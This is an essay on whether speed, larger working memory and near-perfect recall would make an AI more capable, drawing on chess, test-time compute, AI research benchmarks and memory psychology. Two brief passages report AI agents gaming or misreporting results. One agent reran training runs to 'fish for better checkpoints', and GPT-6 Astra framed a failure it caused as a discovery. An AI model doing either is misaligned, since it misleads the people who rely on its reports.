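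The discouraging result for speed in the table's bottom row applies only when the thinker moves on to larger problems. In many contests both sides face the same problem, so a mind a million times faster finishes in a millionth of the time, however the work grows. Customers already pay for extra speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the price of Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode "a remarkably good deal", although the fast mode runs the same model. If the problems do get larger, a rival who wants to handle 20 more assets by the same method needs a million more computers.

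Nobody knows which row describes AI's own progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available to AI, including gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, AI will improve by one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it will also grow tenfold a year. They think either could be true, or anything in between.

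### Faster people

People differ in mental speed, which psychologists measure with simple tasks such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Sheppard and Vernon reviewed fifty years of this research in 2008 and found that faster people tend to score higher on intelligence tests. But the correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.3, for instance, would mean that differences in speed account for only 9% of the variation in scores.

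Even that much may not be due to speed. A brain with healthier connections might be both faster and better at reasoning, without either causing the other. A better test is to speed people up and see whether their reasoning improves. Schubert and colleagues tried this in 2018 with nicotine, which made people process information faster but didn't raise their intelligence scores.

In *Evidence for positive allosteric modulation of cognitive-enhancing effects of nicotine*, volunteers who took nicotine for a test of sustained attention reacted faster and also caught more of the targets. Better attention should have helped Schubert's volunteers too, which makes their unchanged scores a little more surprising. But a drug changes reaction times only slightly. Someone who thinks 5% faster gets the equivalent of three extra minutes in an hour-long test, and any effect on their score would be hard to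 detect. Schubert's experiment is decent evidence that speed doesn't explain why some people are cleverer than others, but we can learn very little from it about a mind that gets an extra year to think.

### Grandmasters with less time

Chess offers much larger differences in thinking time. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games that the same top grandmasters played at about three minutes and at less than 30 seconds a move. They used a strong chess program to find blunders, generally defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the program's choice. According to *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet's reply to their paper, the players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones.

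Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial difference. Gobet replied that cutting the time to less than a sixth had increased blunders by only 36.5%. He argued that if grandmasters chose their moves mainly by calculating ahead, losing five sixths of their calculations should have hurt them more. He thinks they rely mostly on recognising patterns, which takes very little time.

We can extend the trend in the other direction to estimate roughly what extra time would do. If every sixfold increase in time cut blunders by the same proportion, a grandmaster with a million times as long would make about one eleventh as many. In games of 40 moves, that would be one blunder every 55 games instead of one every five. Two points don't establish a trend, so this only illustrates how very small gains from each increase in time can still add up to a lead that wins matches. It may also understate the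 gain, because the program counted only blunders and, as Gobet points out, top players lose more through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders.

The same players also played fast games blindfold, keeping the position in their heads, and made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves. The difference from their blunder rate in ordinary fast games was not statistically significant, though it was substantial in later years of the same tournament.

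Other evidence also suggests that strong chess players don't need much time. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once and so had much less time for each move. His results were only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot said that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long.

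The reason is probably that the number of possible continuations grows so quickly. If every position offers 30 moves, looking *d* moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means examining 30<sup>*d*</sup> sequences. A million-fold speedup then lets a player look only four moves further ahead. But a player who can tell at a glance that just three of the 30 moves deserve attention has only 3<sup>*d*</sup> sequences to examine. The same speedup takes that player more than twelve moves further, so extra time helps Euwe much more than the amateur.

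In his five seconds, however, Euwe drew on years of study. The amateur lost because he had extra time only to think about one position, not to study chess. A player who could study a thousand times as fast might learn to judge positions as well as Euwe in days.

### New programs on old computers

With a chess program, an experimenter can change the thinking time and leave everything else alone. Chess players measure strength in rating points, and a player who is *D* points stronger can expect to score

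1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Suppose that a program gains 50 points each time its thinking time doubles. With twice as long, it would score 57% against an identical program, which is a small advantage. A million times as long is about 20 doublings, or 1,000 points, and would give it 99.7%. Real programs gain less and less from each doubling, partly because very strong programs draw so many of their games, so 99.7% is too high for programs that already play well.

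Running a new program on an old computer shows how much of the improvement in computer chess came from better methods. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, estimated that a modern version of the program Stockfish would be about as strong on a desktop computer from 1994 as Deep Blue was on its supercomputer when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish needs to examine far fewer positions than Deep Blue to play equally well, because it is better at choosing which ones matter.

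In AI generally, too, algorithms have improved faster than hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year and algorithms about three times a year or more. Over ten years, those rates compound to factors of about 58 and 59,000. But much of the improvement in algorithms depended on computing time. Stockfish's developers, for example, test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other many thousands of times, which they could never have done on the computers of 1994.

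### Language models that think for longer

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model spends on a question, such as by reasoning longer or trying many answers. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether it could make up for a smaller model. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 high-school math competition problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them unaided. They then gave the model extra computation in two ways. It either revised its own answer repeatedly or produced many attempts while a second model, the verifier, scored the steps and picked out the most promising ones.

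On problems that the small model could sometimes solve, the extra computation let it outperform a model about 14 times larger that answered only once. It gained very little on the hardest problems, where training a larger model was a better use of computation. The result also depended on how many questions the model had to answer, because a large model is trained once but extra thinking takes more computation on every question.

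Revision worked best on easier problems, where the first attempt was usually on the right track. On harder ones, it was often better to make separate attempts with different approaches. Unlike revisions, which have to come one after another, separate attempts can run on many copies at once. On hard problems, any group large enough to try many approaches can therefore get some of the benefit that people attribute to longer thinking.

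Later experiments found larger effects. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with one billion weights could beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems if it used its extra computation well and had a verifier to score its steps. The best way to use that computation depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the main methods on eight models and four sets of reasoning problems. No method was always best, but when each model used the best method for it, results kept improving as computation increased.

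A steady rise doesn't mean a weaker model will catch up in a reasonable time. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer. Astra scored 72.6% in a simulated 40 minutes per task. Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. As with Euwe and the amateur, the stronger one needed less time, so anyone who looked only at the times would have thought Astra's advantage was speed.

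### Picking out the right answer

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 250 attempts. More attempts don't help if the chance of success on each one is zero.

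*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help in practice, using up to 10,000 per problem. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults on its first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. If it had had a 15.9% chance on each attempt at every fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The other 44% were either impossible for the model or so hard for it that 250 attempts weren't enough.

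The table below converts some of their results into the average gain, in percentage points, per doubling of the number of attempts. In all but one row, a problem counts as solved if any attempt was right.

| Model and task | Fewest attempts | Most attempts | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software faults | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) | 5.0 |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) | 4.3 |
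| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics, one answer chosen | 40.5% (100) | 41.4% (10,000) | 0.1 |
| Pythia models, programming contests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) | 0 |

The most revealing rows are the two for Llama, which produced a correct answer to nearly every problem at least once in 10,000 attempts. But a user needs a single answer, and neither a majority vote nor a second model trained to score answers was very good at choosing the correct one. With these methods, making 100 times as many attempts raised the score by less than one point. At that rate, a model running 10,000 times as fast would gain about two points.

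Pythia's 57% in mathematics is also less impressive than it looks, because many of the answers are probably short numbers that even a tiny model could hit by luck in 10,000 guesses. A contest program has to pass a set of tests, which is much harder to do by luck, and the Pythia models never wrote one that did.

Software and formal mathematics are unusual because a computer can easily reject wrong answers. Test programs showed which of DeepSeek's 250 attempted repairs worked, so it didn't matter that most failed. The same is true of the computer-checked mathematical proofs of 2026. Where no such check exists, the thinker has to judge its own work, and its judgement limits how much it gains from trying again.

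### Research with a larger budget

Research is a better test of long thinking than competition problems, because a researcher has to decide what to try next and when to give up. In 2024 the evaluation organisation METR published RE-Bench, which compared human experts and AI agents on a set of AI research-engineering tasks with equal time budgets. The AI agents did better with two hours, but the humans did better with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

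The agents started well and improved slowly, while the people started slowly and kept improving. For example, if an AI scores 40 points after two hours and gains 3 each time its hours double, while people score 15 and gain 15 per doubling, then after 32 hours (four doublings) the AI has 52 points and the people have 75. Making the AI 10,000 times faster would add about 13 doublings, or 40 points, so it would score 80 within the first two hours, more than people score in 32. Enough speed can make up for learning little from each extra hour, as long as the gains don't stop. If they stopped at 55 points, the faster AI would reach 55 very quickly but get no further.

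A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that such ceilings still exist (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without seeing the paper. Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared the two techniques after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%.

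Both models spent some of their budget repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs overstates how good the method is. If chance typically moves a score by one point (a standard deviation of one), the best of 20 runs of a useless method will score, on average, almost two points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A faster model could have done more of this and reported a larger false improvement.

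The models lacked more than ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and they still fell short of its results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research and write it up, also concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck. But Epoch tried only one research problem and didn't test whether 30,000 hours would have been better than 3,000. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

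### Ordinary work

Epoch has also tested AI on its own staff's work. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff graded the results against the standard they apply to one another, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

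The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Extra time would have helped only if Astra had used it to investigate why so many answers were missing.

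Newer models had mixed results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, had trouble picking out the key findings and relied on their first attempts.

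That last habit is strange given the models' speed. A model that writes 14 times as fast as a person talks could draft an article, criticise it and start again several times before an employee finished one draft. Telling it to do so might help. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they might well have kept the wrong draft, as Llama did with its 10,000 answers.

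These models have read more than any employee and work much faster, so their failures suggest that speed and wide reading aren't enough by themselves. The failures don't show that AI can't acquire the missing judgement. The AI news site The Decoder reports a similar test with 240 real freelance projects, in which human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months as new models came out.

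Better judgement may also make speed matter suddenly. Suppose an employee needs eight hours to write a report and a model needs ten minutes, but someone then has to spend three hours finding and correcting the model's mistakes. Using the model makes the work about 2.5 times as fast. Making the model a hundred times faster raises that only to 2.7 times. But if the next model's reports need no correction, the work becomes 48 times as fast, even if the model is no quicker than before. This has already happened at Epoch with one task, producing basic charts. Epoch dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets such charts right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates them.

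## Whether notes and software can replace working memory

Extra time is also the usual remedy for a small working memory. People who can't keep a whole problem in mind write it down and work through it piece by piece, which is part of what Chollet means when he says that tools can supply most of a machine's memory advantages. Towell calls this the weakest point in Chollet's argument. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can still consider only about seven at a time when working out how they are related. (Cowan's estimate of four chunks would make this objection stronger.) In Towell's view, even the best notes can't reveal a pattern that exists only in the full set.

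### Storing and combining

Suppose a company's invoices can have any combination of three unusual features, and all eight combinations are equally common. An invoice is a forgery whenever it has an odd number of these features.

| Sent at a weekend | Round amount | New supplier | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | genuine |
| yes | no | no | forged |
| no | yes | no | forged |
| no | no | yes | forged |
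| yes | yes | no | genuine |
| yes | no | yes | genuine |
| no | yes | yes | genuine |
| yes | yes | yes | forged |

Half the weekend invoices are forgeries, but so are half the weekday ones. The other two features are just as useless on their own. Pairs don't help either, since half the weekend invoices for round amounts are forgeries too. An auditor can predict every forgery, but only by considering all three features together.

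If the rule depended on ten features, the auditor could still apply it with a notebook by going down the list and remembering only whether the count so far was odd or even. Finding the rule is much harder. With 500 features on record, there are about 20.7 million groups of three and 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> groups of ten. A computer checking a billion groups a second would finish the groups of three in a fiftieth of a second, but would need about 7,800 years for the groups of ten.

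A larger working memory might not help much with that search. Such rules are also very hard to learn for neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, because nine of the right features predict forgeries no better than nine random ones. Towell's argument works best for patterns that are too spread out for a person to notice but whose parts predict the outcome slightly on their own, so that a machine can learn them gradually.

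### Four variables are difficult, five nearly impossible

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues measured how many variables people can relate at once. They gave 30 academics bar graphs showing interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, and asked them to complete sentences describing those interactions. A later version of the task, in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, used graphs about buying cakes and built on simple statements, such as that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones.

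Suppose people prefer fresh cakes by 30 points if the cakes are chocolate and by 10 if they are carrot. The 20-point difference is a two-way interaction. If this difference is 20 points for iced cakes but only 5 for plain ones, the 15-point gap between the two differences is a three-way interaction. Each further variable adds another layer of comparison and doubles the number of bars in a graph of the results.

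According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), Halford's team chose unfamiliar problems so that participants couldn't treat several variables as one chunk. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly when the number of variables rose from three to four. With five, participants did no better than chance, although they were used to interpreting data of this kind. Some said they kept losing information.

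This is good evidence for Towell, because the graphs already stored all the data and the participants still failed to combine it. Halford warns in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that people in demanding jobs, such as coordinating firefighters, may switch to a simpler version of the task when overloaded and so make the wrong decision.

But a spreadsheet could have calculated the five-way interaction. With two options for each variable there are 32 bars, and the calculation adds half of them and subtracts the other half. The person would then have the right number but might still not know how to describe the interaction in words. Halford's further claim that people couldn't understand a five-dimensional world seems too strong, since mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with any number of dimensions. Their notation treats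 all the dimensions alike, so they don't have to picture them.

### Working memory and reasoning

If combining is as important as Towell thinks, people with more working memory should be better at reasoning, and they are. Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal tested both in large groups of US Air Force recruits in 1990. In one task, described in Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, a recruit briefly saw three letters, such as H, N and C, and then had to move each four places along the alphabet, giving L, R and G. The correlations between working memory and reasoning were between 0.80 and 0.90, so high that the paper's title suggested reasoning was little more than working memory.

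Later estimates were mostly lower. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. A reanalysis of 14 data sets that concentrated on reasoning put it at 0.72. The two abilities share about 23% of their variation at a correlation of 0.48, and about 52% at 0.72. The 1990 figures may be too high because some of the memory tests and some of the reasoning tests both involved arithmetic, as Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues point out in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023).

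None of these correlations shows that working memory causes good reasoning, so researchers tried to enlarge people's working memory by training it. An early study, in which volunteers practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days, reported better scores on reasoning tests. Better-controlled studies didn't find this improvement. Hagemann and colleagues describe an analysis of 87 training studies. It found that people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like those they had practised, about 0.3 on other working memory tests, and less than 0.1 on average on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic. In *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, trained volunteers could repeat 8.6 digits instead of 8.1 but were no better at solving analogies.

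This failure counts less against Towell because the training hardly enlarged anyone's working memory. Even if the correlation of 0.72 were entirely causal, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory would raise reasoning by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The studies found a smaller gain than that, which suggests a weaker effect, but they provide very little evidence about how well a mind would reason if it could hold a hundred times as much.

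It is easier to take working memory away than to add it. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 people solve reasoning puzzles while doing a second task. Scores fell when the second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention, and this interference explained 15% of the variation in scores. When the team replaced the puzzles with tests of working memory, the same interference explained 40%. So working memory seems to affect reasoning, but other abilities must matter too.

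People with more working memory usually don't have a larger advantage on puzzles with more rules than on puzzles with fewer. Some researchers had argued from this that working memory has no causal effect on reasoning. But Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) simulated test-takers whose working memory did affect their reasoning, and found that almost any pattern could result, depending on the details of the test.

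### Puzzles with and without notes

Domnick, Zimmer and colleagues (2017) came close to testing Chollet's claim directly in *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning …*. They gave 84 students puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of patterns with one cell missing. The students had to work out three rules and construct the missing pattern. In one version they could enter each part of the solution on the screen as soon as they found it, while in the other they had to finish the whole pattern in their heads first.

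With the screen as a notepad, the students got an average of 28.9 rules right out of 48, compared with 26.2 without it. But the notepad didn't help the students with the smallest working memories most, as it should have if notes made up for a small working memory. The correlation between working memory and puzzle scores was 0.28 with the notepad and 0.27 without it. Domnick and colleagues suggest that working memory may matter earlier, while a person is comparing cells to discover a rule and has nothing to write down yet. The result fits Towell's argument well, though it comes from a pilot study and three rules may not have been enough to strain anyone's memory.

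Extra time seems to have helped people more than notes did. Adam Chuderski tested 1,377 people on working memory and reasoning. Working memory explained all the differences in reasoning among people who had 20 minutes for the reasoning tests, but only 38% among those who had an hour. In Scientific American, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman concludes that people with enough time can compensate for a limited working memory, for instance by drawing diagrams. He also mentions an experiment in which people reasoned better about logical arguments when the premises stayed on a screen than when they only heard them.

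Chuderski's result supports Chollet, since an extra 40 minutes made working memory much less important. But it also suggests that working memory and speed are partly interchangeable. Someone who needs extra time to make up for a small working memory often won't have it when competing against a fast AI.

### Eighty-two digits

People can also make better use of the working memory they have. The most famous case is Steve Faloon. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, the psychologist Anders Ericsson recalls him as about as typical an undergraduate as he could have hoped to find. Ericsson and William Chase read Faloon digits at one per second and asked him to repeat them in order. At first he could recall seven. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* that he had reached 70 after 18 months and more than 200 hours of practice, and his eventual record was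 82.

Faloon was a good long-distance runner, so he turned groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When that didn't work, he used ages and dates. But seven groups of four digits make only 28, so he also kept track of the groups by arranging them in a hierarchy, which he stored in long-term memory. If a person can handle four things at a time, and each can stand for four others, three levels are enough for 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 digits. Another volunteer, who invented her own system of dates and times but didn't use a hierarchy, stopped improving at about 18 digits.

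Faloon's working memory apparently didn't grow. When Chase and Ericsson switched from digits to letters after three months of practice, he could repeat only about six consonants. He also put no more than four groups in each part of the hierarchy, after some early trouble with five. *Can short-term memory be trained?* also concludes that such feats in general rely on long-term memory rather than an enlarged short-term memory.

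Experts in many fields do something similar without trying to. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reviews studies in which chess masters remembered a board almost perfectly after looking at it for 5 to 10 seconds, but did as badly as everyone else when the pieces were placed randomly. In another study, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only six of a scrambled one. Chase and Ericsson concluded that skilled people can store information in long-term memory and retrieve it so quickly that it works like extra working memory.

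Chunking is a better substitute than a notebook, but only for relationships the expert has already learned. In one experiment, players who knew both go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones, saw the same position twice but didn't recognise it because it had been rotated and its colours swapped. When they thought it came from go, they remembered nearly twice as many of the stones that matter in go as of those that matter in gomoku, and the reverse when they thought it came from gomoku. Using a chunk to see one pattern may therefore make an expert more likely to miss another.

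Faloon's hierarchy had a similar drawback. He had stored all 70 digits, but when Chase and Ericsson gave him one group of digits and asked for the group before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds if both were in the same branch and 10 seconds if they were in different branches. An auditor who files payments by supplier has the same problem connecting a payment to a duplicate filed under another supplier's name.

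Towell gives a further reason to doubt that conscious working memory alone determines how many variables people can combine. He accepts that people unconsciously recognise patterns too complex to put into words, as when a mechanic "just knows" that an engine is about to fail. He takes such hunches as a sign of what people miss because conscious thought is so limited. But the mechanic has recognised the pattern and can act on it. With enough practice and feedback, people can combine far more than four variables, even if they can't explain how.

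### Tools that do the combining

A notebook is an unusually weak tool because it only stores information. The spreadsheet in the example of the company's accounts also sorted the payments, which exposed the duplicate. In 1994, David Kirsh and Paul Maglio described something similar in the computer game Tetris. Players often rotated a falling piece on the screen to find out where it would fit, because this was quicker than rotating it in their heads. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce mental work.

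Statistical software can combine many more variables than a person can. Jolly and Chang (2018), in *The Flatland Fallacy*, cite research showing that people who judge school applicants, patients or criminals rely on only a handful of factors even when many more are available. They think scientists have the same weakness. Psychologists have produced two-factor theories of emotion, morality, learning and decision-making, and Jolly and Chang suspect that these theories reflect the limits of psychologists' thinking more than the structure of the mind. They also blame university courses that train students mainly in experiments with two variables. They recommend writing theories as mathematical models, which can include as many variables as the subject requires and make precise predictions that researchers can check.

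So Towell is wrong if he means that external tools can only store information. But somebody usually has to tell ordinary software what to include and what sort of pattern to look for, as with the 400 signs of fraud, and they have to make that choice using their own working memory. Even with these tools, working memory still limits people's ability to notice that there is something to calculate.

### AlphaFold

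Towell's main example of a pattern that people couldn't notice is protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules called residues, often several hundred, and it folds into a shape that depends on how they all affect one another. Biologists tried for decades to predict these shapes, using supercomputers and everything known about chemistry. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely solved the problem in 2020. Towell says it did so by processing the whole network of residues at once, which he considers different in kind from doing what people do at a higher speed.

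Chollet could reply that people built AlphaFold, so it is one of their external tools. They also supplied much of what it needed. It learned from well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had worked out by experiment over half a century. It also used biologists' earlier discovery that two residues often touch in the folded protein if they tend to change together in related species, which is a relationship between only two variables.

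The reply is fair as a claim that people can get the answer, but it is less convincing as evidence that tools make up for human working memory, because AlphaFold learned the decisive patterns without anyone having to see them first. AlphaFold wouldn't count as a human tool under a rule like Genewein and colleagues' 2010 cut-off.

But AlphaFold is also weaker evidence for Towell than he supposes. It largely works by breaking the problem into small pieces and putting them together again, which he says nobody can do because the residues interact in such complicated ways. The 2020 version keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues, and repeatedly corrects each entry by comparing it with others that form a triangle with it. For example, if residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be very far from C.

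A protein with 300 residues has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triangles. Someone with a very large notebook could go through the triangles one at a time, keeping only three residues in mind. Even at five seconds each, far less than the real calculation would take a person, a single round would take 258 days without a break, and AlphaFold does dozens of rounds. So a small working memory slows a person carrying out the method, as it slowed Chuderski's volunteers. The person would also need the method's millions of numerical settings, which AlphaFold found by training on more examples than anyone could work through by hand.

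Towell is right that people can't follow AlphaFold's reasoning as a whole, and he concedes that they can check its answers in a laboratory. Someone who adds up the 32 bars in a five-way interaction is in a similar position. They understand each step and get the correct result, but they don't see why it came out as it did.

### What a million tokens deliver

Towell's objection to notebooks can also be raised against an AI's own working memory. A context window stores a million tokens, but the model doesn't necessarily relate them to one another. The transformer's design allows it to do so, but only experiments can show how well it does this in practice.

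Many early tests hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that repeated some of its words, so a model could succeed by matching them. Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed this shortcut in their 2025 test, NoLiMa. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. All the models tested had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 most scored less than half as well as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The length the models could use was therefore much shorter than advertised, even for a question that required only one connection.

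Those models are now several generations old. GPT-6 Astra's high scores at finding planted items show that it can retrieve information from nearly all of its context window. Its success on ARC-AGI-3, where it did far better with its earlier reasoning in context than with notes, is a better sign that it can also combine that information.

Even a small error rate can matter when a conclusion depends on many connections. If a model makes each connection correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will correctly reach a conclusion that depends on 50 connections only about 61% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>). At 99.9% per connection, that rises to 95%. A model may therefore be able to find a duplicate payment reliably in a context window but not reconstruct a fraud involving fifty companies from a window of the same length. Checking intermediate results would help, as it does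 for people with notebooks.

### Does a tight limit help?

Towell thinks people's small working memory makes them miss things but also gives them their talent for abstraction. People can hold only a few items in mind, so they have to replace details with a simple model, which often works in new situations too. An auditor who can't remember 2,000 payments might notice instead that the company always pays its suppliers on the first of the month, a rule that a machine with perfect recall of the payments might never need. The rule also applies to next year's accounts and makes a payment on the seventeenth stand out.

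The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths made a broader version of this argument in 2020, when he proposed that human intelligence is shaped by people's limited time, limited computing power and slow communication. Neil Lawrence makes a similar argument about how little information people can take in and pass on. If they are right, an AI with a vast working memory might be worse at the kind of thinking that made science possible.

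Language models, however, have tight limits too. A model with 50 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens has only one weight for every 200 tokens, so it can't memorise most of the text and has to find regularities in it. Its developers can still give it a large context window, and can make it summarise what it reads if that helps it think, whereas a person can't switch off the limit on working memory when a problem has too many parts. The simple theories that people prefer are also sometimes too simple, as Jolly and Chang suspect of the two-factor theories in psychology.

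Evidence from people also suggests that a smaller working memory doesn't help with abstraction. People with more working memory tend to reason better, including on puzzles that require them to discover abstract rules. Their capacities differ by only a few items, so the trend might reverse at some much larger capacity, but there is no sign of that yet. A tight limit also isn't enough to produce abstraction. If it were, chimpanzees, who may be able to hold only about two things in mind, should be better at it than people.

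## What near-perfect recall adds

Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter, came about as close as anyone to remembering everything. The psychologist Alexander Luria tested him for almost thirty years, starting in the 1920s, and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist*. Shereshevsky could learn a table of fifty digits in about three minutes and repeat some lists more than fifteen years later. But when Luria gave him a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on, he memorised it one digit at a time and didn't notice the rule. He also had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing.

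Shereshevsky's case shows that someone can remember nearly everything and still miss a simple pattern in it. We can't conclude from it that a great memory makes people bad at abstraction, because he was unusual in other ways, such as seeing colours when he heard sounds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called "infinite, perfect memory" a major direction for future AI, according to MENA TECH's *“Memory” emerges as a key focus in superintelligence debate*. How much such a memory would add to an AI's intelligence depends on what else the AI can do.

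### People with exceptional memories

People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. Aurora LePort and colleagues studied eleven of them in 2012 and found they did about as well as other people on most standard memory tests, such as repeating digits. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested twenty such people for false memories in 2013. After studying a list of words like "bed" and "rest", the twenty were as likely as other people to remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it.

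Memory athletes, who compete at memorising things like shuffled packs of cards, mostly rely on technique. They imagine each item at a different place along a familiar route, then walk the route in their heads. Martin Dresler and colleagues taught this method to ordinary volunteers in 2017. After six weeks of practising for half an hour a day, the volunteers could recall about 62 words from a list of 72, up from 26. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues studied leading memorisers in 2003 and found no sign that they were exceptionally intelligent.

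True eidetic memory, in which someone keeps seeing a picture after it is taken away, seems to occur in a small percentage of children and almost no adults. In the 1970s the psychologist John Merritt published a test for it in newspapers and magazines. Readers had to mentally lay one pattern of dots over another to see a hidden image. About thirty sent in the right answer, but none of the fifteen he visited could do it in front of him.

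In 2007 a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at recalling numerals, but he had practised far more than they had. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed five numerals for about a fifth of a second, then covered them with white squares. Ayumu touched the squares in the right numerical order about 80% of the time, while the students managed about 40%. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that people who practised could match him.

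None of these cases comes near what a computer can store and retrieve, so we can't learn much from them about a mind with perfect memory. But they suggest that recall and reasoning are fairly separate abilities in people, more so than working memory and reasoning.

### Does forgetting help?

Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that memory exists to help animals make good decisions, and that forgetting is part of how it does so. Forgetting discards outdated information and stops an animal from relying too much on the details of past events, which may never recur in quite the same way.

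For example, suppose 80% of invoices with a certain misprint are forgeries, and nothing else distinguishes the forgeries from the genuine invoices. An auditor who judges each new invoice with the misprint by the old one it most resembles is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Another auditor, who has forgotten the individual invoices and remembers only that most were forged, calls every new one a forgery and is right 80% of the time.

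But a machine that remembers every invoice can count them, reach the same conclusion as the forgetful auditor and also be right 80% of the time. It can give last month's invoices more weight than those from ten years ago. If someone later discovers that the forger always used a particular font, the machine can check the invoices it remembers for that font, while the auditor can't. The benefit comes from generalising from memories, which a mind can do without losing them. Forgetting may still be the most efficient way for a brain to generalise.

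### Looking something up and being reminded of it

A searchable library gives people near-perfect recall of anything they think to look up, but, as with the stored accounts, they need a reason to look. Someone who remembered the first $480,000 payment might think of it on seeing the second, without searching for it.

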